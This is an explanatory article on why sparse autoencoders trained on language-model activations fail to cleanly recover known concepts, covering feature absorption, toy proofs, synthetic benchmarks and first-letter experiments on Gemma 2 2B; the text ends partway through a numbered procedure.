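# Known concepts that sparse autoencoders failed to recover cleanly

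## What sparse autoencoders do and how recovery of a known concept is tested

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can understand. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what computations happen inside neural networks. Much of their appeal is that training them requires no labels, so an SAE might find concepts inside a model that nobody had thought to look for. No one has a list of what a language model represents, so this is hard to check directly. Instead, researchers take a concept they already know is present in the model's activity and check whether the SAE has a unit for it. Often the unit is missing, or it fires on only some of the cases it should.

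### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, typically a few thousand, called activations. SAE researchers mostly take activations from the residual stream, the running sum of the earlier layers' outputs, which each layer reads from and adds to. A list of n numbers is also a point in n-dimensional space, and SAEs use the geometry of that space.

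The working hypothesis, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set it out, is that a model represents each feature as a direction in the space. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, where taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". When several features are present at once, the activation is the sum of their directions w, each scaled by the strength a of the feature:

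$$x = a_1 w_1 + a_2 w_2 + \dots$$

A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model seems to need far more features than that. In superposition, the model represents features using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. If any two directions can overlap by a small fixed amount, the number that fit grows exponentially with n.

Elhage and colleagues observed this in a toy network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. Storing features this way causes interference. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and the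 cosine of 72 degrees is 0.31, so if two neighbours are both present at strength 1, a reading along either of them gives 1.31 instead of 1 (*Math for AI safety*, 2026). Errors of that size are tolerable as long as few features are active at once.

Because of superposition, the individual numbers in an activation may not mean anything on their own. Researchers have to find the directions that represent concepts, and there are more of these directions than dimensions.

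### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE tries to find them by rebuilding each activation from a few pieces out of a large stock. It has two parts, an encoder and a decoder, which Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, write as

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

Here x is the activation, a list of n numbers, and f(x) is a much longer list of M numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each of the M entries belongs to one latent. A latent's row in the encoder matrix determines when it fires and how strongly, and its column in the decoder matrix is the direction it adds to the reconstruction x̂. The full set of latents is the dictionary, and M is its width.

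Training adjusts the matrices to make a loss small. In general form the loss is

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on using many latents, and λ sets how much reconstruction the SAE may give up for the sake of sparsity. The main designs differ in the function σ and in the penalty:

- A ReLU SAE sets negative values to zero and pays an L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latents' activations.
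- A TopK SAE keeps the k largest values for each token and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty.
- A JumpReLU SAE sets to zero every value below a threshold, learned separately for each latent, and pays an L0 penalty, which is the number of active latents.

The L1 penalty increases with how strongly latents fire as well as with how many do, so it has the known side effect of shrinking all the activations towards zero. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) introduced JumpReLU SAEs partly to avoid this shrinkage.

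SAE dictionaries contain many latents, but only a small fraction are active on any one token. The Gemma Scope SAEs, which Google DeepMind trained on its open Gemma 2 models, have from about 16,000 to about a million latents. For the later Gemma 3 models, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, released dictionaries in the same size range with an L0, the average number of latents active on one token, between 10 and 150. Even very wide dictionaries reconstruct activations imperfectly. When Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions of a 16-million-latent SAE, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth as much computing power.

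The loss rewards accurate reconstruction from few active latents and doesn't refer to concepts. Researchers hope that the most efficient way to achieve both accuracy and sparsity is to give each feature its own latent. Gao and colleagues describe a limiting case where this fails. An infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct everything perfectly by covering the space densely with latents, but it would explain nothing.

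A latent is a unit of the SAE. A feature is something the language model itself represents, as a direction if the hypothesis above is right. A concept is a property that a person can name and label in data, such as "starts with S" or "harmful intent". Many papers, especially older ones, also call latents "features", which makes it easy to assume that latents match the model's features, when the tests are meant to find out whether they do. Concepts and features may not match one to one either. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) gives the example of "is the letter L", which a model might represent as two features, one for the capital and one for the lowercase letter.

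### Testing for a known concept

The test begins with texts or tokens labelled for whether the concept is present. The negative examples matter as much as the positive ones. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the concept "is a politician". If the negatives are random tokens, few of them concern people, so a detector of people in general will look like a detector of politicians.

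Next, researchers train a linear probe on part of the labelled data and test it on the rest. The probe is a classifier, usually a logistic regression, that multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. If it does well, the information is in the activations, and a single direction is enough to read it off. SAEs are supposed to find concepts represented this way, so it is fair to expect an SAE to recover this one.

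Researchers then test how well a single SAE latent detects the same concept, and they choose that latent in different ways. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, picked the one whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. Gao and colleagues fitted a one-variable logistic regression to every latent for each of 61 labelled datasets and kept the best. A k-sparse probe is a linear classifier that can use only k latents. There are far too many combinations to try, so researchers rank the latents first. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, rank them by how much their average activation differs between positive and negative examples. If the score jumps between k = 1 and k = 2, the concept is probably split across two latents.

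Suppose the data hold 1,000 tokens, of which 100 start with S. The counts below are invented.

| Detector | Fires, correct | Fires, wrong | Silent, wrong | Silent, correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One latent | 60 | 2 | 40 | 898 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Linear probe | 95 | 5 | 5 | 895 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Precision is the share of the latent's firings that are correct, here 60 of 62. Recall is the share of true cases on which it fires, here 60 of 100. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so a low value of either lowers F1. Accuracy would obscure the missed cases, because the latent is right on 95.8% of the tokens, while one that never fired would be right on 90%.

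Another common score, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not depend on a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen other case, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The latent in the table gets about 0.80. The 40 missed tokens all score zero, the same as nearly every token that does not start with S, and no choice of threshold will bring them back. (Gao and colleagues fitted their regressions to the values before the activation function, which is more forgiving, because a latent that stays silent can still have come close to firing.)

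A latent's errors are a clue to what it represents. High precision with low recall suggests that it represents something narrower than the concept. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a unit for French nouns that researchers test as a detector of French. Low precision with high recall suggests that the latent represents something broader than the concept, or that it responds to several unrelated things.

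A probe has an advantage over a latent because it is trained on the labels and can use every dimension of the activations. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a study of a physics model with 256-dimensional activations, found a probe that predicted one kind of reconstruction error with an AUROC of 0.925, while no single latent passed the study's checks for the same task. The authors had expected probes to do better. The size of the gap and which cases the latent misses therefore matter more than the fact that it loses to a probe. A latent that misses borderline cases is a slightly worse classifier, but one that fails to activate on a whole group of clear cases, when its label doesn't mention the exception, will mislead anyone who relies on it.

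High scores can be misleading too, because among tens of thousands of latents, a few will match almost any concept by luck. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared ordinary SAEs with baselines that had part of their weights frozen instead of trained, and the gap on sparse probing was only 0.001 to 0.07. Chance matches raise an SAE's score, though, so they cannot explain a low one. Chanin's audit of SAE benchmarks found that a k-sparse probing test with 113 datasets was the most reliable of the measures tested. Rerunning it on the same SAE with new random seeds changed the accuracy so little that a difference of 0.01 between two SAEs would be meaningful. The test still had trouble ranking close variants of one design, but it is precise enough to show whether SAEs fall well short of probes.

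### Why low recall went unnoticed

Researchers usually name a latent by looking at the texts on which it fires most strongly. If those texts are all about the brain, they call it the brain latent. This makes false positives easy to spot, since an odd text stands out in the list, but it doesn't show which texts about the brain the latent missed, because those never appear in the list.

Automatic labelling can make this worse. Gao and colleagues describe a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". One popular automated method gives the explanation "fires on the word stop" a high score because it covers every case where the unit fires. The method gives little weight to other uses of "stop", where the unit doesn't fire.

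*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic's study of its model Claude 3 Sonnet, tested the precision of four example latents. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, graded about 1,000 activations of each latent for how well the text fitted the label, and strong activations did very well. The study reports "more difficulty" with recall, which it calls sensitivity, because it is hard to produce text about a concept without bias and because a latent may stand for something narrower than its label. In its one basic check of recall, the Golden Gate Bridge latent fired on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages.

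Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reported a proper attempt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated 160,000 snippets of text for relevance to each of the four labels, and the researchers checked whether the matching latent fired anywhere in the relevant ones. The bridge appeared too rarely to test. The other three latents, for brain sciences, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions, did not fire on most of the snippets where their concept was present. The tourist-attractions latent did not fire on any token in a passage about Angkor Wat. Anthropic asked readers to treat the result like preliminary work shared at a lab meeting, but the criterion was generous, since a latent had to fire on only one token in a snippet to count as a detection.

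*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) describes a less demanding test that does not use labels. The researchers had a language model write new texts resembling those on which a latent fires, then counted how often it fired on the new ones. Of 1,347 latents with very good interpretability scores, 82 (6%) fired on at most half of the new texts, including 23 that fired on at most a fifth. That share is small, but the researchers had filtered out rare latents and may have favoured simple ones. Poorly written texts do not seem to explain the failures, since human judges found 79% of the texts that failed to trigger a latent indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for actual examples. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries got wider. Most latents fire fairly reliably on text like their own examples, but, as in Anthropic's result,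 a latent can still miss most of what its label covers, which matters because people rely on the label.

### What a probe cannot show

A good probe score shows that information can be decoded from the activations, but not that the model uses it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared models trained on ordinary data with models trained on control data where a linguistic property, such as tense, did not help with the task. Probes recovered the property about equally well from both. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that an activation can also carry information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

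The direction a probe finds doesn't reliably show what the model itself uses, either. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) decomposed a probe for true and false statements into SAE latents, then switched off sets of latents to see whether the model's behaviour flipped. Choosing latents by taking their activation statistics into account gave a flip rate of 17.6%, nearly three times the rate for the latents that best matched the probe's direction.

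An SAE has to reconstruct the whole activation, including the parts the model ignores, so a missed concept is a gap in its account of the activation. The gap matters for explaining the model's behaviour only if the model relies on the concept. To establish that it does, researchers have to change the activation and observe the effect on the output.

The known failures are of four kinds. In feature absorption, a more specific latent activates in place of a general concept's latent in some of the concept's cases. In feature splitting, several narrower latents divide the concept among themselves. In feature hedging, the dictionary has too few latents, and one of them mixes the concept with others that tend to occur alongside it. In the fourth kind, the dictionary has no latent for the concept.

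## How a sparsity penalty hides a general concept inside specific ones

Feature absorption can occur when one concept implies another, as the word "short" implies a word that starts with S. Chanin and colleagues, who named the effect, say two features form a hierarchy when one of them, the child, is never active without the other, the parent. The parent can be active without the child, as it is in "snake" or "seven". An SAE with a latent for each feature can lower its sparsity penalty by leaving the parent's latent off whenever the child's latent is on.

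### "Starts with S" and "short", step by step

Suppose a language model represents "starts with S" as a direction f₁ and the word "short" as a direction f₂, and that the two directions are perpendicular and have length 1. If we ignore everything else the model represents about a token, the activation for "snake" is f₁ and the activation for "short" is f₁ + f₂.

The dictionary a researcher would hope for has one latent that reads and writes f₁ and another that reads and writes f₂. On "short" both fire, and their outputs add up to f₁ + f₂. The reconstruction is exact, at the price of two active latents. A different pair of latents gives the same reconstruction with only one active:

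| Latent | Encoder fires on | Decoder adds |
|---|---|---|
| General, without absorption | words starting with S | "starts with S" |
| Specific, without absorption | "short" | "short" |
| General, with absorption | words starting with S, except "short" | "starts with S" |
| Specific, with absorption | "short" | "short" and "starts with S" |

An ordinary encoder row can produce this exception, because it can have a positive weight along the "starts with S" direction, f₁, and a negative one along the "short" direction, f₂. If the row is f₁ − f₂, the general latent's activation is 1 on "snake" and 1 − 1 = 0 on "short". The specific latent still fires on "short", but its decoder column is now f₁ + f₂, so it adds both directions to the reconstruction. The reconstruction remains exact, so a probe for "starts with S" would give the reconstructed activation for "short" the same score as the original.

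The problem is hard to see when someone reads the latents one at a time. The general latent fires only on words starting with S, so its top examples look perfect. Comparing its decoder column with a probe would not reveal the problem either, because only the encoder has changed and the column still points exactly along "starts with S". The specific latent fires only on "short", so a reader would naturally label it "short" and miss the spelling information in its output. Chanin and colleagues found a pair like this in one of the Gemma Scope SAEs.

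### The proof that absorption lowers the loss

To turn the example into a proof, Chanin and colleagues introduce a number δ between 0 and 1 for how much of the parent the child's latent has taken over. Writing e for a latent's encoder row and d for its decoder column, they set

$$e_1 = f_1 - \delta f_2, \qquad d_1 = f_1$$

$$e_2 = f_2, \qquad d_2 = f_2 + \delta f_1$$

At δ = 0 these are the desired latents, and at δ = 1 absorption is complete. The SAE has a ReLU encoder, no biases and an L1 penalty, and every active feature has strength 1.

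When the parent is active alone, the activation is f₁. The parent's latent fires at 1, the child's latent stays at 0, and the reconstruction is f₁. When both features are active, the parent's latent fires at 1 − δ and the child's latent at 1, which gives

$$\hat{x} = (1-\delta)\,f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

The δ terms cancel, so the reconstruction is perfect for every value of δ. The child never occurs alone, so there is no other case to check. What does change with δ is the sparsity cost. If p₁₁ is the probability that both features are active and p₁₀ the probability that only the parent is, the expected sum of the two latents' activations is

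$$S(\delta) = p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}, \qquad \frac{dS}{d\delta} = -p_{11}$$

The slope is negative if the two features ever occur together. Reconstruction doesn't depend on δ, so the total loss is lowest at δ = 1.

In the toy model that Chanin and colleagues trained, the parent feature fires on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, always with the parent. Both therefore fire on 5% of inputs (p₁₁ = 0.05), and the parent fires alone on 20% (p₁₀ = 0.20). Full absorption lowers the sparsity penalty from 0.05 × 2 + 0.20 = 0.30 to 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25. It also lowers the recall of the parent's latent from 100% to 80%, because the latent misses 5 of every 25 inputs where the parent is active.

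If any firing counts, the parent latent's recall stays at 100% until δ reaches 1, because the latent still fires on the shared inputs, only more weakly. A penalty on the number of active latents would also stay the same until that point, when two active latents become one, whereas the L1 penalty falls with every step towards absorption.

The proof lets the child's decoder column grow longer as δ increases, but SAEs commonly hold every column at length 1, since otherwise they could shrink the L1 penalty just by lengthening the columns and firing more weakly. With the length fixed, the child's latent has to fire at √(1 + δ²) to write the same output, which is about 1.41 at full absorption. The penalty there is then about 0.27 instead of 0.25, but it still falls all the way from δ = 0 to δ = 1. A blog post on the experiments, *Toy models of feature absorption in SAEs*, lists sample activations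 from a trained SAE in which the absorbing latent fires at 1.42.

### A parent with several children

Chanin and colleagues prove this only for a parent with one child, but real parents have many, and the same arithmetic can be extended to them. Suppose the parent is still active on 25% of inputs but has four children, each active on 5% and never two at once. The parent is then active alone on the remaining 5%. Without absorption, the sparsity penalty, calculated as in the proof, is 0.20 × 2 + 0.05 = 0.45. Each child that absorbs the parent lowers the penalty by 0.05 and the recall of the parent's latent by 20 percentage points. When all four have absorbed it, the penalty is 0.25 and the recall is 20%.

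Precision stays at 100% throughout, since the parent's latent never fires when the parent concept is absent. If a fifth child of the same size also absorbed the parent, the parent's latent would never fire at all. The dictionary would then have no latent for the parent, although every reconstruction would still be exact. A child can absorb its parent only if the child has its own latent, so wider dictionaries, which have room for more specific latents, create more opportunities for absorption. Chanin and colleagues measured more absorption in wider and sparser SAEs.

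The calculation assumes that only one child concept is present at a time. If two absorbing latents fire together, each adds a copy of the parent's direction, so the reconstruction contains it twice. In this respect, first letters are nearly as prone to absorption as a concept can be, because a token is only ever one word, whereas a passage of text can be about several things at once.

What happens when several children are active together is the subject of a calculation by Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*. In their model each child's direction consists of the shared parent direction plus a perpendicular part of its own, of length α. When k children are active, an SAE can use k child latents, which reconstruct the activation exactly and cost λk, where λ is the penalty per active latent. Or it can use a single latent for the parent, which costs λ and leaves a squared error of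 α²k. The single parent latent is cheaper when

$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

Zhang and colleagues also call this outcome absorption, but they note that their definition differs from that of Chanin and colleagues. It is nearly the reverse of what happens to "starts with S", because here the specific concepts disappear into the general one. With only one child active, the threshold is infinite, so child latents are always the better strategy. Each of these child latents includes the parent's direction, as the "short" latent does after absorption. When Zhang and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on data of this kind, the switch between the two strategies came roughly where the formula predicts in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, all with 16 children, the dictionaries kept a parent latent alongside latents for the children's own parts.

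### What trained toy models do

The toy experiments test whether an SAE trained from random weights learns absorption. Chanin and colleagues placed four perpendicular features in a 50-dimensional space and trained an SAE with four latents on 100 million activations. One feature fired on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When all four fired independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly, with one latent per feature.

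The researchers then changed only the feature that fired on 5% of inputs, so that it fired only when the 25% feature was also active. The SAE learned the absorbing solution for that pair and still recovered the two independent features perfectly. Independent features also sometimes fire together, so co-occurrence alone was not enough to cause absorption. But an independent feature often fires without the other, and a latent that writes both directions would be wrong on those inputs.

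With features of fixed strength, the parent's latent went completely silent on the shared inputs. Features in a language model probably vary in strength, so Chanin and colleagues also let the parent's strength vary slightly around 1. The result was what they call partial absorption:

| Parent's strength | Child's strength | Parent's latent | Child's latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
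| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

The child's latent adds parent and child in a fixed ratio, so it cannot match changes in the parent's strength. The parent's latent makes up any shortfall. These readings closely fit the proof's formulas once the decoder columns are scaled to length 1. With δ = 0.78, the formulas give 1.27 for the child's latent and 1 − 0.78 = 0.22 for the parent's, then 0.90 − 0.78 = 0.12 for the parent's in the next row. In the last row, the child's latent already supplies more than the parent's full strength, so the parent's latent shuts off. A small change in a concept's strength can therefore determine whether its latent fires on a clear case of it.

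Partial absorption also appeared when the hierarchy had exceptions. In another run, 5% of the child's firings occurred without the parent. The parent's latent fired at 1.00 when the parent was active alone and at 0.67 when both were active, so δ was about a third. A researcher who checked only whether the latent fired would see no problem, but a threshold of 0.8 would miss every case where both were active.

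How complete the absorption is in this situation depends on the strength of the penalty. *Toy models of feature absorption in SAEs* reports a version of the 95% experiment in which raising the L1 coefficient from 0.005 to 0.02 turned partial absorption into full absorption, so the parent's latent stopped firing on inputs that contained both features. This caused an error on the rare inputs where the child appeared alone. The child's latent fired at 0.70 on those inputs and added roughly equal amounts of parent and child to the reconstruction, which therefore contained about half a unit of the parent when the input had none. With a strong enough penalty, full absorption still gives a lower total loss, because the error occurs on only one child input in 20 and the sparsity penalty is lower on the other 19.

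The post also describes a run with ten features in nine dimensions, which forces the features into superposition. The parent's latent had the same gap in that run. In all these cases, absorption requires the encoder and decoder to differ, and it disappeared in the toy models when the researchers made the two share weights.

Absorption can also occur without an L1 penalty. Chanin and colleagues tried a batch TopK SAE, which keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of inputs, an average of k per input. They used 12 perpendicular features. The parent fired on 40% of inputs, the child on 60% of those, and the other ten features on 15% each. With k = 2, the SAE absorbed the parent as clearly as the L1 SAE had.

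In this toy example, an average of 0.40 + 0.24 + 1.50 = 2.14 features are active, slightly more than the budget of two latents allows. Absorption removes one latent from every shared input and lowers the average to 1.90, so the SAE can represent everything within the budget. With a fixed budget, training therefore favors absorption because it improves reconstruction, rather than because it lowers a penalty. But the experiment set the budget just below what the ideal dictionary needs, so it doesn't show how a batch TopK SAE would behave with a larger budget.

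### Whether training reaches the cheaper solution

The proof compares solutions within one family of weights, which Chanin and colleagues chose because it runs from no absorption to full absorption. It doesn't rule out a solution outside the family with lower loss, and it doesn't show that training arrives at δ = 1. But the slope is −p₁₁ at every δ, including δ = 0, so even if an SAE that meets the proof's assumptions started training at the ideal pair of latents, small changes to the weights would lower the loss.

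The choice of dictionary family is less of a concern than it may seem in the simplest case, where there are only two nested features. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) summarises a theorem on this case from an agenda of open mathematical problems in AI safety. If every input gets the best possible code, the best of all dictionaries has one latent on the parent and one on the joint direction of parent and child, which is full absorption. The theorem does not cover more than two features, or real SAEs, which have to compute their codes with a single encoder layer.

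Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, study absorption using a loss with no sparsity penalty. They look for points where training can get stuck, meaning that neither the encoder nor the decoder can improve while the other stays fixed. When a parent concept has several children, these points can include some with absorption. In their example, a "dog" latent covers golden retrievers, huskies and German shepherds but not border collies, which have their own latent. The analysis shows that such points can exist, but how often training ends at one is an empirical question.

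### An experiment that found neither recovery nor merging

Plascencia studied that question on a larger synthetic dataset. The same agenda had specified the experiment in advance, including the data, the training procedure and the definition of each outcome. The dataset had 256 true features in 64 dimensions, arranged in 128 potential parent-child pairs. The plan varied the share of pairs that were nested (11 values), the L1 penalty (five values) and the dictionary width (128, 256 or 512 latents), giving 165 settings with 20 random starts each. Plascencia ran ten of those settings, for a total of 200 fits.

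A fit recovered the dictionary if every true feature had its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. A fit contained a merge if some latent was close to a mixture of two features but not to either feature alone. None of the 200 fits recovered the dictionary, and none contained a merge. Across all fits, 215 of 51,200 features had a matching latent.

The fits instead ended in a state Plascencia calls "diffuse". The SAEs reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, but the median cosine between a true feature and its closest latent was typically only 0.5 to 0.7. The codes were also far too dense. With no nesting and 256 latents, about 48% of the latents fired on each input, or some 123 latents for about eight active features. Training one setting for twice as long raised the median cosine from 0.727 to 0.729. Plascencia then tested all 165 settings with ordinary training on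 small random batches. Those 3,300 fits produced no recoveries or merges either, although the 128-latent dictionaries were too narrow to recover 256 features anyway.

This weakens the argument that a trained SAE will absorb features because absorption lowers the sparsity penalty. It also means that accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee the SAE has found the right features. Nesting can't cause the diffuse state, because the state looked much the same whether none or all of the pairs were nested.

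The experiment is weaker evidence against absorption itself, because absorption requires the SAE to have found a latent for the parent, which it rarely had in these fits. The incentive to absorb was also small. A nested child fired on only one input in 1,024, compared with one in 20 in the toy model, so the slope p₁₁ was about 50 times smaller. Plascencia points out that nesting and rarity changed together in this design, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Feature strengths also varied between 1 and 2, and the toy runs suggest that such variation weakens absorption. Finally, the definition of a merge would miss mild absorption. At a δ of a third, as in the toy with 95% co-occurrence, the child's latent still has a cosine of about 0.95 with the child, which is too close to count as a mixture.

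These SAEs also look quite different from those researchers use on language models, such as Gemma Scope 2, where on average under 1% of the latents are active on a token.

### When synthetic tests recover features and when they don't

In other synthetic experiments, some SAEs recovered most of the features and others recovered almost none. One test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used 3,200 features with no hierarchy. Several common designs, including JumpReLU, explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, while a TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them in one version of the test. Tang and colleagues tested SAEs on 1,000 synthetic features and found that, at a cosine threshold of 0.95, ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs recovered none and a TopK SAE recovered 85%.

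*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides the most realistic of these datasets. It has 16,384 features, including 10,880 in hierarchies with mutually exclusive children, and some features are correlated. The best SAEs had an average F1 of about 0.88 when each latent served as a detector for its closest-matching feature. Logistic-regression probes for the 4,096 most frequent features averaged 0.974. So trained SAEs can find latents that track nested features fairly well, though with more errors than probes. Absorption is only one possible cause of this gap, since the SAEs also had only a quarter as many latents as there were features.

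Plascencia suggests crowding as one possible reason for the diffuse state, that is, too many features active at once for the size of the space. Dividing the average number of active features by the number of dimensions gives a rough comparison:

| Test | Features | Dimensions | Active at once | Active per dimension | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chanin and colleagues, four-feature toy | 4 | 50 | 0.4 | 0.01 | exact recovery, or absorption if nested |
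| Tang and colleagues | 1,000 | 768 | about 10 | 0.01 | TopK 85%, ReLU 0% |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 16,384 | 768 | 34 | 0.04 | best average F1 0.88 |
| Plascencia, no nesting | 256 | 64 | 8 | 0.13 | almost none |
| *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | 0.20 | almost none, except TopK in one version |

Recovery tends to get worse down the table, but there are exceptions at both ends, where TopK did much better than its rivals. Plascencia tested only the older ReLU design with an L1 penalty. The last column also mixes different measures. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, warns that a recovery percentage depends on how researchers match latents to features, and that a result holds only for the kind of synthetic data that produced it.

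Nobody knows how many features are active at once in a language model, or how many of them are nested, so we can't tell from the table where a real SAE belongs. But if absorption happens in a real SAE, researchers should be able to find a general latent that fails to fire on particular clear cases of its concept. On each of those cases, a more specific latent should fire and supply the general concept's direction.

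## First-letter tests on real language models

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B, using the first letter of a word as the known concept, and found it in every SAE they tested. Other researchers have since rerun and revised the test, and some of their results don't fit the simple account of a child feature inside its parent.

### Why spelling makes a good test

Chanin and colleagues point out that researchers know the correct first-letter label for every token in the vocabulary, whereas labels for "tourist attraction" depend on someone's judgement. Each token made of English letters also belongs to exactly one of 26 classes. If a latent for S fails to fire on "short" or fires on "table", it has clearly made an error.

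Naming a word's first letter is harder for a language model than it looks, because the model receives a word like "short" as a single token, not as five letters. It has to learn during training which letter each token starts with. When Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B ten worked examples, it reliably named the first letter of both short and long tokens, although it got worse at spelling out whole words as they got longer.

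The main experiments use prompts with the template `{token} has the first letter: {capitalized_first_letter}`. One example gives the answers for "tartan" (T) and "mirth" (M), then ends with "dog has the first letter:", which the model should continue with D. The researchers took residual-stream activations at the token "dog", where the model first has to look up the spelling. They trained a logistic-regression probe for each of the 26 letters, using 80% of the vocabulary for training and 20% for testing. They also ran the Gemma Scope residual-stream SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents on the same activations.

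### Letter latents compared with probes

When the researchers compared the latents' encoder directions with the probes, one or at most two latents usually stood out for each letter. Selecting latents with a one-latent sparse probe gave nearly identical results. These SAEs therefore generally have latents aligned with first letters, but no SAE matched the probes' F1 score.

Letter latents failed in different ways depending on the SAE's sparsity. At low L0, they had high precision and low recall, and at high L0 the reverse. Average F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. The best L0 varied by letter, however, and rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0.

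Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, reran the test on layer 12 of the same model with 168,964 tokens and 36 SAEs from SAEBench. Their probe got 95.8% of test tokens right. For four of the TopK SAEs, the latents closest to the probes scored as follows, averaged over the letters:

| Dictionary width | L0 | Precision | F1 |
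|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 40 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| 65,000 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| 65,000 | 160 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| 65,000 | 640 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

In the second row, a precision of 0.80 and an F1 of 0.39 imply that a typical letter latent fired on roughly a quarter of its letter's tokens. In the last row, each latent fired on at least half the tokens of, on average, 8.9 different letters rather than one. At the same L0 of 40, the narrow dictionary did much better than the wide one. Absorption would produce this difference if the extra latents in the wide dictionary took over individual words.

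### The missing "short"

Chanin and colleagues traced one such gap in an SAE with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59 at layer 3. Its latent 6510 detects "starts with S" with an F1 of 0.81. In a prompt with a series of S words, it fired on all of them except "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of that word, such as "short" and "SHORT", fired there instead. Yet the probe classifies "short" correctly, and the model can spell it.

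Latent 1085's decoder direction has a cosine of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the cosine for latent 6510. But latent 1085 fires on "short" about five times as strongly as latent 6510 fires on other S words, so it adds a similar amount of the probe direction. In the proof that absorption lowers the loss, parent and child were equally strong, and the absorbing latent had a cosine of 0.71 with its parent. The part of latent 1085's direction unrelated to the letter is about eight times as long as the related part, so even someone who compared its direction with the probe's could easily miss the spelling information.

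To test whether the model uses that information, the researchers ablated latents one at a time, which means setting a latent's activation to zero and letting the model continue from the altered activation. They added the SAE's reconstruction error back in, so inserting the SAE did not change the output by itself. A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, before converting the scores into probabilities. With g for a logit and y for the correct letter, the researchers measured

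$$m = g_y - \frac{1}{25}\sum_{l \neq y} g_l$$

The metric m is the correct letter's logit minus the average logit of the other 25 letters. Ablating latent 1085 lowered m by more than 6, while every other latent had an effect well below 0.5. Because probabilities depend exponentially on logits, a drop of 6 cuts the probability of S relative to that of a typical other letter by a factor of about 400.

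The effect could still have come from something else in latent 1085, since most of its direction isn't about spelling. The researchers therefore removed the component along the probe direction and repeated the ablation. The effect disappeared, even though removing a component with a cosine of 0.12 leaves more than 99% of the vector's length. So on this token, the model uses the small component along the probe direction to answer S, and latent 6510 plays no part.

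Gaps like this also matter when SAEs are used to edit a model. In another experiment, Chanin and colleagues switched off the latent for a word's true first letter and turned on the latent for a random new letter at its usual strength. With the best SAEs, in layers 7 to 9, the model often changed its answer, but the effect varied widely between tokens. For some, the answer switched completely, and for others it did not change at all. Absorption would produce this result, because switching off latent 6510 cannot remove the S from "short", but weak or misaligned latents could also produce it.

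### Measuring the absorption rate

To find out how common such cases are, Chanin and colleagues turned the case study into an automatic count for each letter:

1. Find the main latents for the letter with k-sparse probes. Start with the best single latent and count another as part of the concept if adding it raises F1 by more than 0.03. This keeps the test from counting a harmless division, such as one latent for capital L and another for lowercase, as absorption.
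2. Collect the test tokens that the logistic-regression probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is silent. If there are more than 200, sample 200 of them.
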